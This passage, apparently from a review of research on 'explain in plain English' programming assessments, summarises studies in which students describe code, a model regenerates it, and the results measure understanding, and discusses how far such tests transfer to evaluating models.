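A failed round trip counts against the student, but the model may have generated the wrong code from a good explanation. Nguyen and colleagues studied this problem with 120 students at three US colleges who had taken one programming course. Each student described eight of 48 exercises to Codex. The students worked from examples of inputs and outputs instead of code, so the experiment tests only the second half of the round trip, from description to code. Students solved 57% of their exercises on average, and only 24% of all attempts succeeded, even though the exercises resembled ones from their own courses.

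Some of these failures had little to do with the wording. When students resubmitted a description unchanged, Codex usually wrote a different function, and eight of these resubmissions succeeded. One student asked, "if I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?" Students also edited descriptions and got the same wrong code back. This happened in 70 of the 340 exercises that students abandoned.

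A student's grade could also depend on which model the teacher picks. Babe and colleagues took descriptions that had worked with Codex on a student's first try and gave them to other models. StarCoderBase, an open model, wrote correct code from them 65.3% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 44.8%, although GPT-3.5 scored higher on the HumanEval benchmark, 48.1% to 30.4%.

Most failures seem to start with the description. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) listed the facts that a description of each exercise needed, such as rounding a bill to two decimal places. A student's last attempt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained all of these facts and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. This comparison is slightly circular, because the researchers drew up the lists partly by looking at what successful descriptions contained. Replacing students' loose vocabulary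 with correct technical terms didn't reliably help.

In a few cases, the model generated incorrect code from a complete description. One student was describing code that totals the mass of the planets in a collection that also held other objects, and wrote "If the key is a planet". The collection was called `planets`, so the generated code checked whether each item was in the collection, which is always true.

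A fact missing from an explanation doesn't prove that the student misunderstood the program, either. The student may know that the bill is rounded but not mention it because they assume the model will infer it. A newer model would probably misread fewer good explanations than Codex did, but it would also be better at completing vague ones, so it could make the grading more lenient.

### From students to models

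Tests on students and tests on models share several weaknesses. For example, a line-by-line description can pass, and so can a guess based on the function's name or inputs. The rule that all five regenerated programs must pass would therefore be useful for models too.

The agreement figures don't apply to descriptions written by models. The kappa of 0.58 comes from beginners' exam answers, and model-written descriptions would contain a different mix of mistakes. Researchers would have to grade those descriptions by hand to find out how closely the test results match human grades.

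A line-by-line answer is also weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a student. A beginner who writes one has at least shown that they can read each statement, which is part of what the course teaches. Even small models can do this for most short functions. But the wording of the question may lead both students and models to answer this way. Education researchers have suggested that some students narrate the code because they misunderstand what "explain" means in the question, and SONAR's descriptions became somewhat more abstract when the prompt changed.

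The biggest difference from testing a model on its own descriptions is that the student writes the explanation and a separate model generates the code. A student who thinks that `sorted` puts the largest value first will fail, because GPT-4 doesn't make the same mistake and follows the wrong explanation. A model that did make the mistake could turn its own wrong description back into working code and pass. Denny and colleagues found that explanations with misconceptions nearly always fail. This is good evidence for using an independent generator, but not for trusting a model that regenerates code from its own descriptions.

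The independence also has a drawback. The student who wrote "in between y and z" failed because GPT-4 interpreted the letters literally, whereas a model might have interpreted its own shorthand correctly. Testing a model on its own descriptions therefore makes unfair failures less likely but undeserved passes more likely.

Students can also have a model write the explanation for them. One of the longest passing answers at Auckland contains the phrase "Here's a breakdown of how the code works", which Denny and colleagues take as a sign that a model wrote it. If they are right, the pass shows only that one model could describe the function well enough for another to rebuild it.
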